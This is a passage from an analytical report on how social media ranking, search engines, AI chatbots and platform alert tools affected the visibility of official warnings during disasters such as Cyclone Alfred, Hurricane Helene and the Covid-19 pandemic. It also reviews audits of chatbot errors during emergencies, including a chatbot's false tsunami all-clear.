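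The researchers attribute this pattern to "algorithmic audiencing," their term for platforms promoting and suppressing messages for economic gain. Their comparison can't show that this was the cause, because an agency's Facebook post and a creator's Instagram reel differ in author, app, format and content, and any of these differences could explain why the reel reached more people. An agency could learn much more about the effect of format by posting the same warning as both text and a reel, from the same account at the same time.

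Widely seen information also isn't much use if it is out of date. Naomi Smith writes that forecasters warned residents on Monday, March 3, that the storm would probably arrive on Thursday or Friday. By Wednesday, people expected it on Thursday night, but it stalled and didn't reach land until early Saturday. A popular reel from Wednesday could therefore have kept circulating with the wrong day.

The study's most useful finding may be that administrators of Facebook groups, including groups for migrant communities, copied official information into groups whose members needed it. An administrator can translate a warning, add the name of the local shelter and answer questions from people who don't follow the state emergency service.

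Pirasteh and colleagues call these groups "largely immune" to algorithmic audiencing. This seems too strong, at least for members who read the posts in Facebook's main feed, which ranks group posts along with everything else. Members who open the group directly may avoid that ranking, so it makes sense for administrators to ask them to do so during a storm.

The team's longer report, *Social media analytics to explore community experiences of Tropical Cyclone Alfred* (Marx, Pirasteh and Bahl, 2025), drew on public posts from X, Facebook and Instagram. Its publisher, Natural Hazards Research Australia, recommends that agencies work through community ambassadors, make more short videos for apps such as TikTok and use Reddit for discussions they can control better. The advice on community ambassadors has the firmest basis, because the researchers saw group administrators doing this work. The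 report doesn't list TikTok or Reddit among its sources, so the advice about them is more speculative.

### Warnings that send people to an app

Two months later, floods on the Mid North Coast of New South Wales killed five people and gave residents much less time to prepare. *Community experiences of the Mid North Coast Floods* (Marx, 2026) studied 29,679 comments on 858 posts from May 16 to 25, 2025. Posts by NSW Incident Alerts, an unofficial Facebook page that collects and republishes warnings, received 54% of the comments.

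Marx argues that agencies reach fewer people when their posts send users to official apps and maps. Platforms want users to stay, he writes, so their algorithms demote posts that lead elsewhere and favor unofficial pages that keep people talking.

However, Marx didn't measure reach, so he couldn't compare the views of posts with and without links. The number of comments is a poor substitute, because a resident can tap a link to the flood map, see that the road is closed and start packing without leaving a comment. For the claim about algorithms, Marx cites a 2021 paper by Riemer and Peter about free speech on social media. It is plausible, since Twitter's ranked feed showed far fewer links than its chronological feed in 2022 and 2023, but most of the activity in these floods was on Facebook.

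An agency could test the claim fairly cheaply. For each pair of similar warnings, it could randomly choose one to include a link to the map, put the essential instructions in both posts, and compare how many people each post reached in the first hour. The test should use routine flood watches, because nobody should experiment with evacuation orders.

Some official posts did well during the floods. A post by Fire and Rescue NSW, the state fire service, drew about 1,700 comments, second only to an Incident Alerts post with about 2,200. The fire service's most-shared post had about 2,100 shares, compared with about 3,600 for the leading Incident Alerts post. This makes it unlikely that the feed systematically hid agencies' posts, though it doesn't rule out a smaller penalty for links.

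Much of the trouble came from the official warnings. The State Emergency Service issued more than 1,200 during the floods, and Marx found that the number of official posts overwhelmed some people. A resident of Taree might need only a handful of these warnings, and those for other towns could hide the right one even if there were no rumors. Incident Alerts could make this worse because it combined warnings for particular towns into one statewide stream.

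Some agencies weren't posting on every platform either. The NSW Rural Fire Service's X account had no posts after 2021, and several other accounts had been inactive for months. On Facebook, people struggled to tell whether warnings for a river catchment or local government area covered their town. One resident asked the NSW Reconstruction Authority, "What about taree," and learned that the town was part of the MidCoast area.

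Marx recommends linking away from social media less often. Putting the essential instructions in the post makes sense whether or not algorithms penalize links. But copies of a post that calls a road open will keep circulating after the road closes, whereas a live map can be updated. The safest format is probably a post that includes the town's name, instructions, the time and a link to the live map.

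### Dogs and politics during hurricanes

Warnings also compete with posts that aren't rumors. In *Harnessing text information for enhanced hurricane resilience and public engagement* (2024), Yefang Liang and Jose Ramirez-Marquez of the Stevens Institute of Technology grouped tweets about hurricanes Harvey, Florence, Imelda and Laura into topics and identified the 50 most active for each storm.

During Harvey, 24 of the 50 topics were about dogs affected by the flooding and seven were about public safety, according to Crisis Response Journal's *Here's how social media derails safety communications during hurricane season*. During Florence, rescue and safety messages made up 19 of the 50 topics, but more than half of the topics were about animals or politics. Debates about climate change accounted for almost a quarter of the topics during Imelda.

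Counting topics can misrepresent how much attention each subject received. If the seven safety topics during Harvey had contained 20,000 tweets each and the 24 dog topics 2,000 each, there would have been almost three times as many tweets about safety as about dogs. The count also depends on how finely the method divides subjects, since one large conversation about flooded shelters could be one topic or ten.

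In the Mid North Coast floods, residents weighed the difficulty of moving their pets when they decided whether to leave. A tweet about a shelter that accepts dogs could therefore persuade someone to go, and classifying the tweet as chatter would overlook that effect.

Ramirez-Marquez calls the competition for attention "zero-sum," which is true of the top ten places in one person's feed but not of a whole platform. A person in Ohio who reads about a rescued dog doesn't take a warning away from a person in Houston. The topic counts combine all of these readers, so they show what people talked about during the storms but not whether those in danger saw the warnings. The researchers found that descriptions of the storm drew more engagement than safety messages, so they suggest putting both in the same post.

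### People without a working connection

For some residents, getting online at all may be a bigger obstacle than ranking. An EF-4 tornado, the second-strongest category, struck the small town of Rolling Fork, Mississippi, on the night of March 24, 2023, killing 17 people. Cory Armstrong and Matthew Van Dyke tracked posts about it on X over 120 days and interviewed forecasters and emergency managers. Claims Journal's *Study Explores Social Media's Role in Tornado Disaster Communication* (2026) reports that people shared weather information most before and just after the tornado.

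Most of the officials interviewed worried about poor broadband, limited news coverage and an audience scattered across too many outlets. The nearest city with a broadcast news station was 85 miles away, and about 30% of residents lived in rented mobile homes. The officials couldn't see residents' feeds, so they might not have noticed if warnings ranked low. But a person who is asleep or has no internet connection will miss a warning in a feed however high it ranks. Someone in a mobile home also needs to know where to find sturdier shelter, so a warning to "take cover" is not enough.

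Hurricane Helene caused similar problems in western North Carolina in September 2024. *After the Flood Came the Lies* (Long, 2026) reports that 911 operators in Rutherford County received more than 500 requests about missing people within hours, while fallen cell towers and power outages cut people off. The county asked its public transit director, Kerry Giles, to answer phones, handle the press and send residents information about rescues and supplies. With one person doing all of this, rumors could outnumber official posts however feeds sorted them.

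A weak connection can also make the order of posts more important. Atmos' *The Hurricane Conspiracies Made It Clear—We're Going Climate Delulu* reports that a Helene survivor identified as Otto found viral falsehoods filling their limited bandwidth in place of information from agencies and local aid groups. If a phone can load only five posts before the signal drops, its user won't see a warning ranked sixth. Otto's is one person's account, but it describes a real way for ranking to do more damage in an emergency than in an ordinary week, and researchers who record feeds on fast desktop connections would miss it.

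### How rumors have affected people's actions

The clearest evidence of harm is of threats against disaster responders and people who work with the weather. After Hurricane Helene, authorities arrested an armed man accused of threatening workers from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). After the Texas floods of July 2025, employees of Rainmaker, a cloud-seeding company that people falsely blamed for the rain, received more than 100 death threats. The Center collected both cases from other sources, mainly the press.

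It also describes a man who disabled a weather radar in Oklahoma City, and an extremist group that pledged to disable as many government weather radars as possible because it believed they could alter the weather. Forecasters use radar to detect tornadoes, so a rumor that leads someone to destroy one can delay an agency in issuing a warning. These are only a few cases, and we don't know whether the people involved found the rumors in a ranked feed, a private chat or somewhere else.

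Rumors also take up officials' time. Scientific American's *Why Disasters Like Hurricanes Milton and Helene Unleash So Much Misinformation* (2024) describes a web page that FEMA set up to answer false claims after Helene. Congressman Chuck Edwards, who represents part of western North Carolina, said that falsehoods were diverting resources from the recovery. Nobody seems to have measured how much time is lost. Agencies may be able to save some of that time by preparing replies in advance, because many of the rumors return every year. In June 2026, before the wildfire season had peaked, Climate Action Against Disinformation's *A Summer of Extreme Lies* warned of "predictable" falsehoods.

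The strongest claim that people went without help appears in AlterNet's reprint of a Grist story, Bittle (2026), *Life-saving disaster relief sabotaged by right-wing trolls*. According to AlterNet's summary, rumors and harassment forced federal agencies to halt field operations and left victims without aid. To judge the harm, we would need to know how many teams stopped work, for how long, and how many people went without help as a result.

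Rumors may also keep people from asking for aid. After the 2023 Maui fires, accounts claimed that FEMA would seize the homes of people who applied, according to the original Grist story. The claim was especially frightening in a community with a history of losing land to colonization. The Center reports that false claims about FEMA also discouraged some people from applying after Helene. These reports don't compare applications from similarly damaged neighborhoods where the rumor spread early and late, which could help show whether it had this effect.

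There is even less evidence about evacuation, the decision that matters most. *Sentiment and Social Signals in the Climate Crisis* (2025), a survey of research, lists unverified reports about evacuation zones among the rumors that spread quickly during the Los Angeles fires. A false post saying "Zone 4 can stay" could kill someone, while many people could read about a globalist plot and still leave on time. But the view counts for Jones combine all of his misleading posts, and none of these studies counts how many residents stayed, left late or drove toward danger because of a false post.

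Many of the first-hand accounts of evacuation trouble in the Mid North Coast comments concern official tools. Residents told Marx's team that government apps, traffic maps and council websites contradicted one another, and that some roads shown as open were impassable. One person about to drive alone from Port Macquarie to Sydney had "all the apps" and still asked strangers on Facebook whether the roads were open.

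## Search engines, video search and AI answers in emergencies

The driver who asked strangers on Facebook about the road to Sydney could also have typed the question into a search engine. Unlike a feed, the engine could have used the question itself to rank pages. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) lists some of the other signals that engines use: a page's title and text, the wording of links to it, what other people searched for and clicked, and, for some queries, the searcher's location.

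Search engines also weigh a site's authority, meaning its standing as a reliable source. Google calls high-stakes queries "Your Money or Your Life." In May 2025 it promised its AI summaries would meet "an even higher bar" for reliable sources on such queries, according to The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025).

GovTech's *It's Not Just a Social Media Problem* explains that search engines learn from what people click, so enticing falsehoods can rise in the results. Suppose 1,000 people search for a local dam during a flood, and 300 click "Dam has failed" while 100 click the county's "Dam status: normal." An engine that learned only from clicks would put the false headline first. It would also get no click from a resident who reads "Zone 4: leave now" in the preview under a link and then leaves. An engine has to give authority enough weight to keep the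 county's page on top even when it gets fewer clicks.

Rank matters even more in search than in a feed. Golebiewski and boyd report that Bing users went to the second page of results for fewer than 3% of queries, so very few people would see an evacuation page ranked eleventh.

### Data voids in the first hours

A data void is a search query for which little reliable material exists. Golebiewski, who worked on Bing, coined the term in 2018. His example of a quiet data void is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of about 500 people. A search for it returned mostly pages that weather and real estate sites generate automatically for every town. Anyone who wrote a few new pages with the town's name could probably have reached the first page of results.

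Most voids do no harm until an event makes many people search for the same words. Few people had ever searched for Sutherland Springs, Texas, before news broke that a gunman had attacked a church there, which Golebiewski and boyd date to November 4, 2017. People on Twitter and Reddit then tried to link the town, and later the gunman, to the left-wing movement Antifa. Within hours they had influenced the first page of search results and the suggestions that appear as a user types. Newsweek covered the claim under a headline that attributed it to far-right media, but search pages showed only "'Antifa' Responsible for Sutherland Springs Murders…"

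That case shows how people can fill a void on purpose, though the false claim was about blame, not safety, and nobody counted how many searchers believed it. A wildfire can create a void without any manipulation. When the Boyles Fire started in Lake County, hardly any web page could have contained its name. The first evacuation order may exist only as a phone alert or a map image, which a search engine may be unable to match to a query. Pages about an older fire on the same roads match the query well.

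A void differs from demotion because there may be no official page to demote. Removing bad results doesn't fill the void, since new ones can take their place. The practical remedy is for the county to publish a plain text page within minutes, giving the name of the fire, the towns and the time, though the engine still has to find the page and rate it as reliable.

Autocomplete, the list of suggested queries under the search box, has a similar weakness because it draws on earlier searches. At the start of a flood, it reflects what people searched for before the flood. Later, thousands of people may type "dam failure" to check a rumor that a dam has failed, and the engine may then suggest those words to people who hadn't heard the rumor. Sutherland Springs is one documented case of a false association entering autocomplete during breaking news, but it doesn't show how often this happens in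 natural disasters.

### Six search engines on one day in February 2020

Researchers audited search engines more thoroughly during the Covid-19 pandemic than in any fire or storm. For *How search engines disseminate information about COVID-19*, Makhortykh, Urman and Ulloa (2020) ran 200 automated browsers on February 26, 2020, two weeks before the World Health Organization (WHO) called the outbreak a pandemic. The browsers, with their histories erased, simultaneously searched for "coronavirus" in English, Russian and Chinese on Google, Bing, Yahoo, DuckDuckGo, Yandex and Baidu.

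Most pairs of search engines shared less than 25% of their results, and Google and DuckDuckGo shared almost none. Low overlap isn't necessarily a problem, because two engines could return different pages with the same safety advice, such as washing hands.

The engines also returned different kinds of sources. Among the 20 most frequent English results, health organizations supplied almost half on Bing but less than a quarter on Google, Yahoo and Yandex. Google favored government sites, including those of city councils. Yahoo favored recent news reports, and Yandex's top results included an alternative site called coronavirusleaks.com. So engines that all rank by relevance and authority can still differ in which sources they treat as authoritative. The researchers classified sites and didn't check individual claims, so a correct article on an alternative site would still have counted against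 Yandex.

Identical browsers also got different results from the same engine. On Google and Bing, this mostly affected results below the top ten, while DuckDuckGo and Yandex also varied the top ten. Results for "coronavirus" varied more than those for established topics such as "US elections." The researchers suggest that engines may experiment more when they have little past data on a topic, and they ask whether engines should stop randomizing results in public emergencies. Randomization could place a shelter list third for some residents and thirteenth for others, so chance would affect who sees it.

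Google's results also differed more the farther apart two searchers were, according to earlier work that Ulloa and colleagues review. Tailoring results to the searcher's location should help with "evacuation near me," but it could hurt a daughter in Chicago searching on behalf of her parents in Paradise, California.

### YouTube during the pandemic

YouTube is a search engine as well as a feed, second only to Google by volume. Marchal and Au (2020), in *Coronavirus EXPLAINED*, examined YouTube's results on March 20, 2020, for four queries popular in the UK: "coronavirus UK," "coronavirus China," "coronavirus symptoms" and "coronavirus conspiracy." They took the top 20 results and 60 related videos for each query, 320 videos in all.

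Fewer than 2% of the videos in the sample, at most six, made unsubstantiated claims about the virus's origin, spread or cure. For the query "coronavirus UK," 16 of the top 20 results were professional news reports. This is a good result for YouTube, especially since one of the queries was almost a request for conspiracy theories. Junk and highly politicized videos drew the most comments, about 9,000 per million views, but made up little of the sample, so YouTube can't have been choosing videos mainly by their number of comments.

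Official guidance did much worse. Marchal and Au found that channels run by bodies such as the WHO and Britain's National Health Service rarely appeared. The Oxford Internet Institute, where both worked, put government and public health agencies at 0.3% of the videos, or one out of 320. Marchal and Au blame YouTube's incentives, which they think reward likability over expertise. But they didn't count how many official videos existed for those queries, so we can't tell whether YouTube ranked them low or the agencies had made very few.

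The sample also reflects YouTube's recommendations more than the study's design suggests, because only 80 of the 320 videos were search results and the rest came from YouTube's related videos. The researchers collected them through an interface for software developers, which can return different results from the public site.

A day later, another team looked at the most viewed English-language videos about the virus. Removing duplicates and ineligible videos left 69, with about 258 million views, according to Medical News Today. Healthcare in Europe's *Experts find COVID-19 fake news* reports that more than a quarter contained misleading or inaccurate information. Government and expert videos were accurate but lacked popular appeal. *From science to politics* followed the most viewed videos until August 2020 and found that public health authorities contributed the fewest.

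*Algorithmic Behaviors Across Regions* (Jung, Juneja and Mitra, 2024) audited YouTube search in early 2023, after the company had had three years to adjust it. Over ten days, the study's sock puppet accounts ran searches from three cities in the United States and three in South Africa and collected 915,000 results. Of the top-ten results, 31.55% contained Covid-19 misinformation.

| Videos examined | Share with false or misleading claims |
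|---|---|
| Results and related videos for four popular queries, March 20, 2020 | under 2% |
| Most viewed videos, March 21, 2020 | over 25% |
| Top-ten results for 48 queries about false claims, early 2023 | 31.55% |

The studies differ too much for these figures to show that YouTube's search got fifteen times worse. The 2023 queries came from eight topics that fact-checkers had chosen because false claims about them persisted, and they included "bill gates vaccine chip" and "5g conspiracy." People who already believe a rumor may well search this way, but most people looking up symptoms or a vaccine clinic don't. The teams also defined misinformation differently. Still, the contrast between the two samples from March 2020 is a reason not to judge search by view counts.

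The difference between countries is easier to interpret because every sock puppet account used the same English queries. South African accounts got more misinformation than American ones, especially when results were in YouTube's default order. The researchers used identical twin accounts to rule out chance, but they couldn't tell whether YouTube moderated less carefully for South Africa or had different videos to offer there.

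In one of their preliminary tests, YouTube chose results by the location of the internet connection and ignored the coordinates the browser supplied. If it still does this, an evacuee whose phone connects through a distant city could get that city's results while standing near the fire.

### Vaccine searches on Amazon

People also search online shops, which have less reason than search engines to rank results by authority. In *Auditing E-Commerce Platforms for Algorithmically Curated Vaccine Misinformation*, Juneja and Mitra (2021) ran 48 vaccine-related queries on Amazon for 15 days, sorted the results in five ways and collected 36,000 results. They labeled each product, such as a book, T-shirt or supplement, as promoting misinformation, debunking it or doing neither.

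Of Amazon's results, 10.47% contained misinformation, 8.99% debunked it, and the remaining four in five or so did neither. The default "featured" order returned a lot of misinformation, while sorting by newest arrivals returned a lot of debunking. Amazon also ranked misinformation above debunking, particularly when the researchers sorted by customer reviews or lowest price. Reviews are a poor measure of accuracy because satisfied customers can give a false book five stars.

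The researchers then gave accounts different histories over seven days. Accounts that clicked on misleading products got more misinformation in their recommendations than accounts that clicked on neutral or debunking ones. Clicking on a misleading product put more misinformation on the homepage than adding it to the cart did. On this one site, a user's history didn't affect autocomplete, or search results sorted by reviews, lowest price or newest arrivals, though these tools still returned plenty of misinformation.

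Someone worried about wildfire smoke or contaminated water may go to Amazon to buy a mask or a filter. The study doesn't show whether Amazon would recommend a useless one.

### Google's warnings about its own results

Google has tried to warn people about data voids with banners for results that are unreliable, don't match the query well or are changing rapidly. Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested these banners in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, using 1.4 million queries that people on social media had urged others to look up. They ran every query in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024.

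Google's banner for unreliable results appeared on 301 queries in the first round, or about one in 4,700, on even fewer in the second, and on none in the third. The average quality of the sites in the results rose only from 0.782 to 0.792 on a scale up to 1, so Google probably dropped the banner instead of fixing the problem.

While the banner existed, it appeared inconsistently. The researchers repeated the 301 queries about every four and a half hours, and on average 3.2% of the queries that showed a banner no longer showed it at the next check. Banners also never appeared when a query limited the results to a single site, even one with a quality score of zero.

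Robertson and colleagues then trained a model to recognize similar pages and found 29 to 58 times as many unreliable sets of results as Google had marked. That estimate depends on the model, which was trained on Google's inconsistent labels. But a simple cutoff based on the sites' average quality gave a similar number, so Google does seem to have missed most of the unreliable sets.

The banner for rapidly changing results, the one most relevant to emergencies, appeared on only two queries in each of the first two rounds and ten in the third. This is weak evidence that Google rarely uses it, because the researchers searched for words that people had shared earlier. By the time they searched, any gap in the results from the first hours of a flood had probably filled.

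No published audit seems to have recorded search results for evacuation or shelter queries during a fire, storm or earthquake. Newer work focuses on the AI answers that now appear above the links, and most of it concerns politics and war.

### A false all-clear during a tsunami warning

On July 29, 2025, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Russia's Pacific coast. Authorities issued a tsunami warning for Hawaii at 2:43 p.m. Grok, the chatbot built into X, replied to users that the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center had canceled it at 3:23 p.m. and added, "Hawaii is safe." But the center kept the warning in force until after 10:30 p.m., according to an SFGATE story published in The Star. The waves hadn't yet arrived when Grok said the warning was canceled. They did no major damage, so nobody seems to have died because of the error.

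Four minutes after the supposed cancellation, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way, so two neighbors asking the same question could have received opposite instructions. People also complained about Google's AI summaries, but at least one critic had prompted the summary by adding "+ai" to the search, so that example doesn't show what an ordinary search would have produced. Google replied that its search results update quickly and that it was showing a dedicated alert for the event.

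An error like Grok's is different from ranking a warning too low. A determined user can still scroll down to an official page in eighth place, whereas an AI answer can replace the warning with its opposite. Ranking may still be partly responsible, because many chatbots search the web before answering and could pick an outdated page. The page could also be wrong, or the model could misstate a correct one. SFGATE found that Grok had cited its sources incorrectly, which suggests the model was at fault, but we can't rule out the other causes without a record of what it retrieved.

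Grok also gave inaccurate and conflicting answers in the first days of the war between Israel and Iran that June, according to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), which analyzed about 130,000 posts. These results are more than a year old, and companies have replaced their models since.

### The Cal Fire chatbot

The closest thing to a test of how AI answers evacuation questions covers a single chatbot, which California's fire agency, Cal Fire, offers to the public. Reporters at The Markup questioned it in May and June 2025 for *California's fire protection agency made an AI chatbot* (2025). The chatbot drew its answers from two official websites, which are among the most authoritative sources available.

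The reporters found no false answers about fires, but many of the chatbot's answers were out of date or missing. On June 16, it said the Ranch Fire was 50% contained, based on a June 10 update, although containment had reached 85%. It couldn't provide information about evacuation orders. A question about an "evacuation kit" produced a list of supplies, but one about a "go bag" produced only a link or a reply that it wasn't sure.

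Some of these failures are much more dangerous than others. A person who gets a link instead of a packing list loses a minute. An old containment figure made this fire look worse than it was, but the same delay could make a growing fire look safer than it is. A false statement that there are no evacuation orders could persuade someone to stay.

Cal Fire's proposed fix carries some of that last risk. Issac Sanchez, a deputy communications chief, said that when a fire has no evacuation orders, the bot should answer that there don't appear to be any. But law enforcement issues the orders, not Cal Fire. If a sheriff issues one at 3:10 and the bot's data is from 2:50, the bot should answer, "I don't know, check with the sheriff." A bot should report that there are no orders only if it has a live connection to the agency that issues them, and it should include the time of its last update.

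*AI4Fire* (Zhao, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 AI models on wildfire tasks such as spotting smoke and forecasting staffing. On questions about a database of past fires, the six main models each answered at most 16% correctly from memory, but at least 88% with a tool for looking up the records. However, five of the six forecast staffing less accurately when given information about similar days from past fires. None of the tasks involved deciding whether a resident should leave, and a sheriff's orders during a fire are much messier than a finished database.

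### Chatbots compared with search links

The best recent comparison is NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines. The questions were about 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had promoted since December, such as the claim that Ukraine had bombed one of its own monasteries. Half the questions were neutral, and half assumed the story was true.

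Chatbots clearly debunked the story about three-quarters of the time, so roughly 45 of their 180 answers were muddled or wrong. NPR then counted only the worst failures, which were AI answers that didn't challenge the story at all and first pages of search results where every relevant link repeated it. By that measure, chatbots failed less often than search links, but the AI summaries above those links failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Bing's failed to debunk most of them.

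This test favors links in one respect, because a page of results passed if a single relevant link avoided repeating the falsehood, even if nine others repeated it. Chatbots still did better, which is encouraging, but many of the stories were weeks or months old, and journalists had had time to check them. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools make more mistakes when reliable sources are scarce, so a data void can mislead chatbots as well as search engines. In a test by the British fact-checkers Full Fact, Grok and one of Google's Gemini models answered some claims correctly by citing Full Fact's own articles once they were online, but no such article will exist ten minutes after an earthquake.

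Google objected that the questions were rare and unrepresentative of normal use. That may be true, but questions like "Is Zone 4 evacuating?" are also rare until there is an emergency, when the answer matters.

Chatbots used to decline more questions. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that by August 2025 they answered every prompt in a separate NewsGuard audit, and that NewsGuard concluded they had become more prone to repeating falsehoods during breaking news. In an evacuation, it is better for a chatbot to decline to answer and send people to the county's website than to guess confidently.

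The order of information in an answer matters as well as its accuracy. When Meta's chatbot was asked about Ukrainian soldiers supposedly staying in France illegally, it repeated the false story and stated only in the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation. An answer about a flooded road could similarly bury a warning that the information may be out of date.

Citations only partly help users check AI answers. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources didn't support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries, according to NPR. Most of those claims lacked a citation and weren't invented, but someone deciding which bridge to cross can't easily tell which claims are invented.

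Nobody seems to have published a test of how the major chatbots answer questions about evacuation, shelter and warnings during a real emergency. Such a test would be fairly cheap to run. Asking six chatbots twenty questions, each in five wordings, every half hour for twelve hours would produce 14,400 answers. Researchers could compare each answer with an archive of official orders, grade it as correct, out of date, missing or false, and save its citations to trace the cause of any error. They would need to use the public apps for at least part of the test, because OpenAI objected that Full Fact had tested its models through a developer connection that differs from what consumers use.

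### Search compared with feeds

A system that weighs authority can probably keep most false claims off the first page when many reliable sites already cover the subject. The YouTube results for common queries in March 2020 support this, and so does Google's preference for government sites a month earlier. Neither study included a feed for comparison, so we can't tell how much of this came from weighing authority rather than from users asking a clear question.

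The evidence that search surfaces official guidance more reliably than a feed is much weaker. YouTube mostly treated news outlets as authoritative sources and returned almost nothing from health agencies. Posts from official accounts made up about 5% of X's ranked feed in 2023, compared with 0.3% on YouTube. But the X figure may include politicians, and a feed of posts isn't comparable with a list of videos.

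A search engine that favors county sites may rank yesterday's order above a volunteer's correct report. Officials also make new mistakes. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) reports that an Alabama emergency manager published an inaccurate chatbot-made graphic of Hurricane Isaias's winds around the time of the storm in October 2026. A system that ranked by authority alone would have placed that graphic above a meteorologist's correction on a personal blog.

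Search also helps only people who know they need to search. Carole Billingham learned that people were evacuating the Costco from her Facebook feed, without looking it up. A resident who smells smoke can type a question into a search engine, but someone who hasn't noticed the fire has to hear about it from a phone alert, a neighbor or a feed.

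## Boosts, panels, filters and blocks that override the ranking

An override is a rule or human decision that changes what a platform's ordinary ranking would show. Platforms can use one to show a warning to people who haven't searched for it and whose feeds would rank it far down. Examples of overrides include an alert panel above the search results and a temporary boost for reliable news. Overrides can also remove safety information, since a spam filter can take down an evacuation order that the ranking would have placed first.

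### Google's alerts

Google runs several kinds of emergency alert, each with its own trigger.

| Alert | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| Public alert | An authorized agency issues a warning |
| SOS Alert | Google staff judge that a crisis is serious and that enough official information is available |
| Fire alert | A model finds a fire's boundary in satellite images |
| Flood forecast | A river passes its warning level, or a model predicts that it will |
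| Android earthquake alert | Phones near the epicenter detect the first seismic waves |

Public alerts depend least on Google's judgment. According to Google's guide for agencies, people see an alert if they search for a place with an active warning or search from inside the affected area. Phones in the area can also get a notification. The alerts use the Common Alerting Protocol, a standard format with separate fields for the area and expiration time, so software can remove each alert when it expires. Google doesn't guarantee that users will see every alert.

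SOS Alerts need more preparation because teams collect material from agencies, first responders, news outlets and aid groups. Google's *SOS Alerts FAQs* lists the availability of official content as one factor in whether an alert appears. If a small county hasn't yet published anything about a fire, a search could therefore return neither a useful result nor a panel. Google also warns that an alert may be missing because staff are still gathering and verifying information. Checking information first is sensible, but in a fast fire the panel may come too late.

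The panel's contents depend on the searcher's location. Someone near the crisis may get emergency phone numbers, while someone far away may get a donation link. The donation link suits most distant searchers, but not a woman in Chicago searching on behalf of her parents in Paradise.

Google's notifications can reach people who aren't searching, if their phone's location setting is on and, on an iPhone, they have installed the Google app. Google requires more confidence in its global flood forecasts to send them as notifications than to show them in search. Its fire alerts can miss fires that are small or hidden by cloud, so there may be a fire even when a resident sees no alert.

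Google's *Impact* page reports 3.6 billion views of crisis alerts across Search, Maps and Android over 12 months. Matias and Brandt (2026), in *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience*, report a similar rate for 2025, averaging more than 10 million views a day, and partnerships with official alert agencies in over 100 countries. The view counts combine many kinds of crisis and don't show how many people saw the alerts.

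Android's earthquake system can warn people without an agency issuing an alert or a user searching for one. Android phones sense the fast, weak waves that arrive first, and Google sends alerts ahead of the slower, destructive ones. According to *Android's Earthquake Alerts System is getting smarter* (Kerns, 2026), Google expanded the system from 98 countries and regions to more than 200 in October 2026, and it has delivered over a billion alerts since 2021.

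An alert that bypasses ranking can still fail. When a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck Turkey in February 2023, Google's alert system badly underestimated its size. Google later acknowledged that it had sent only 469 of its most urgent warnings for that earthquake, although about 10 million people were close enough to receive one.

### Shelves and panels on YouTube and Facebook

YouTube puts a Breaking News shelf on its homepage when a major event happens in the user's country. It uses Google News to identify these events, which can include natural disasters. But YouTube describes the shelf as covering news "of national importance," so a fire that displaces 4,000 people in one county may not qualify.

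In 2026, YouTube still listed two more overrides for its search page. A Top News shelf appears when a search matches one of the day's main stories, and users can't dismiss it. YouTube says a panel of developing news may also appear for a significant event. Both draw on news sources, so they wouldn't do much about the near absence of health agencies that Marchal and Au found in 2020. YouTube says it aims to show videos from public health institutions in search results for topics such as vaccines. We don't have view counts for the shelf or the panel, so we can't compare their reach with that of Google's alerts.

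In 2018 Facebook began testing local alerts, a tool for agencies. Eligible government and emergency pages could mark a post as an alert, and Facebook would then label it, show it to more of the page's followers and notify those who lived in the affected area. This is a good design for a county with a large following, since the people who know about the danger decide when to boost a post. It does less for tourists and residents who don't follow the page. There is no public reach figure comparable to Google's, and it's unclear how many agencies still use the tool in 2026.

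During the Covid-19 pandemic, Facebook also placed an information center at the top of people's feeds. In April 2020 the company said that the center and related pop-ups had directed more than 2 billion people to health authorities, and that over 350 million, about one in six, had clicked through. Some of the others may have learned what they needed from the panel itself, but the figures don't show how many read it.

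### Ranking vaccine posts by trustworthiness

A panel appears above or beside the feed and doesn't change the order of posts. In early 2021, Facebook researchers tried changing the order, ranking vaccine posts by trustworthiness instead of engagement for more than 6,000 users in the United States, Mexico, Brazil and the Philippines. The Los Angeles Times' *As anti-vaccine comments began proliferating, Facebook froze* (2021) reports from internal documents that these users saw nearly 12% less content with claims that fact-checkers had debunked, and 8% more content from bodies such as the World Health Organization.

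This is some of the best evidence that engagement-based ranking made official guidance less visible in a real emergency, because Facebook changed the ranking for some users during a pandemic and measured what they saw. But the effect was modest. A user who had been seeing 25 posts a month from health agencies would have seen 27. The figures don't show whether the extra posts reached people who would otherwise have seen none, or whether anyone got vaccinated as a result.

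Employees wanted to launch the change as soon as possible. Facebook shelved some of the study's suggestions and adopted others about a month later, while states were still rolling out vaccines. The company said it had needed time to consider and implement the suggestions. By July, Facebook (2021) said publicly that it had already acted on all eight of the US surgeon general's recommendations to platforms, including one to redesign recommendation algorithms to avoid amplifying misinformation.

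An agency's post can rank first and still have many comments under it telling people to ignore it. Facebook's own research that February found that up to 60% of comments on vaccine posts were hostile or reluctant, and the company was bad at detecting such comments in English and almost unable to detect them in other languages. One researcher proposed turning off comments on vaccine posts until detection improved, but Facebook didn't do it.

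### Cutting the weight on predicted reshares

What happened at Facebook in 2020 was more complicated than Mark Zuckerberg refusing to make health information safer, which is how people often summarize the documents that former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021.

In 2018 Facebook began ranking posts by "meaningful social interactions," or MSI. Under its internal point system, a like was worth 1 point, a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment or reshare 30, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). One part of the formula, called downstream MSI, raised a post if the system predicted that people further along the chain of reshares would share it or comment on it.

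Facebook's data scientists found that misinformation was unusually common among reshares. In early tests, lowering the downstream prediction for civic and health content reduced the spread of false posts, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. In *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin list the internal launch note among the documents they published.

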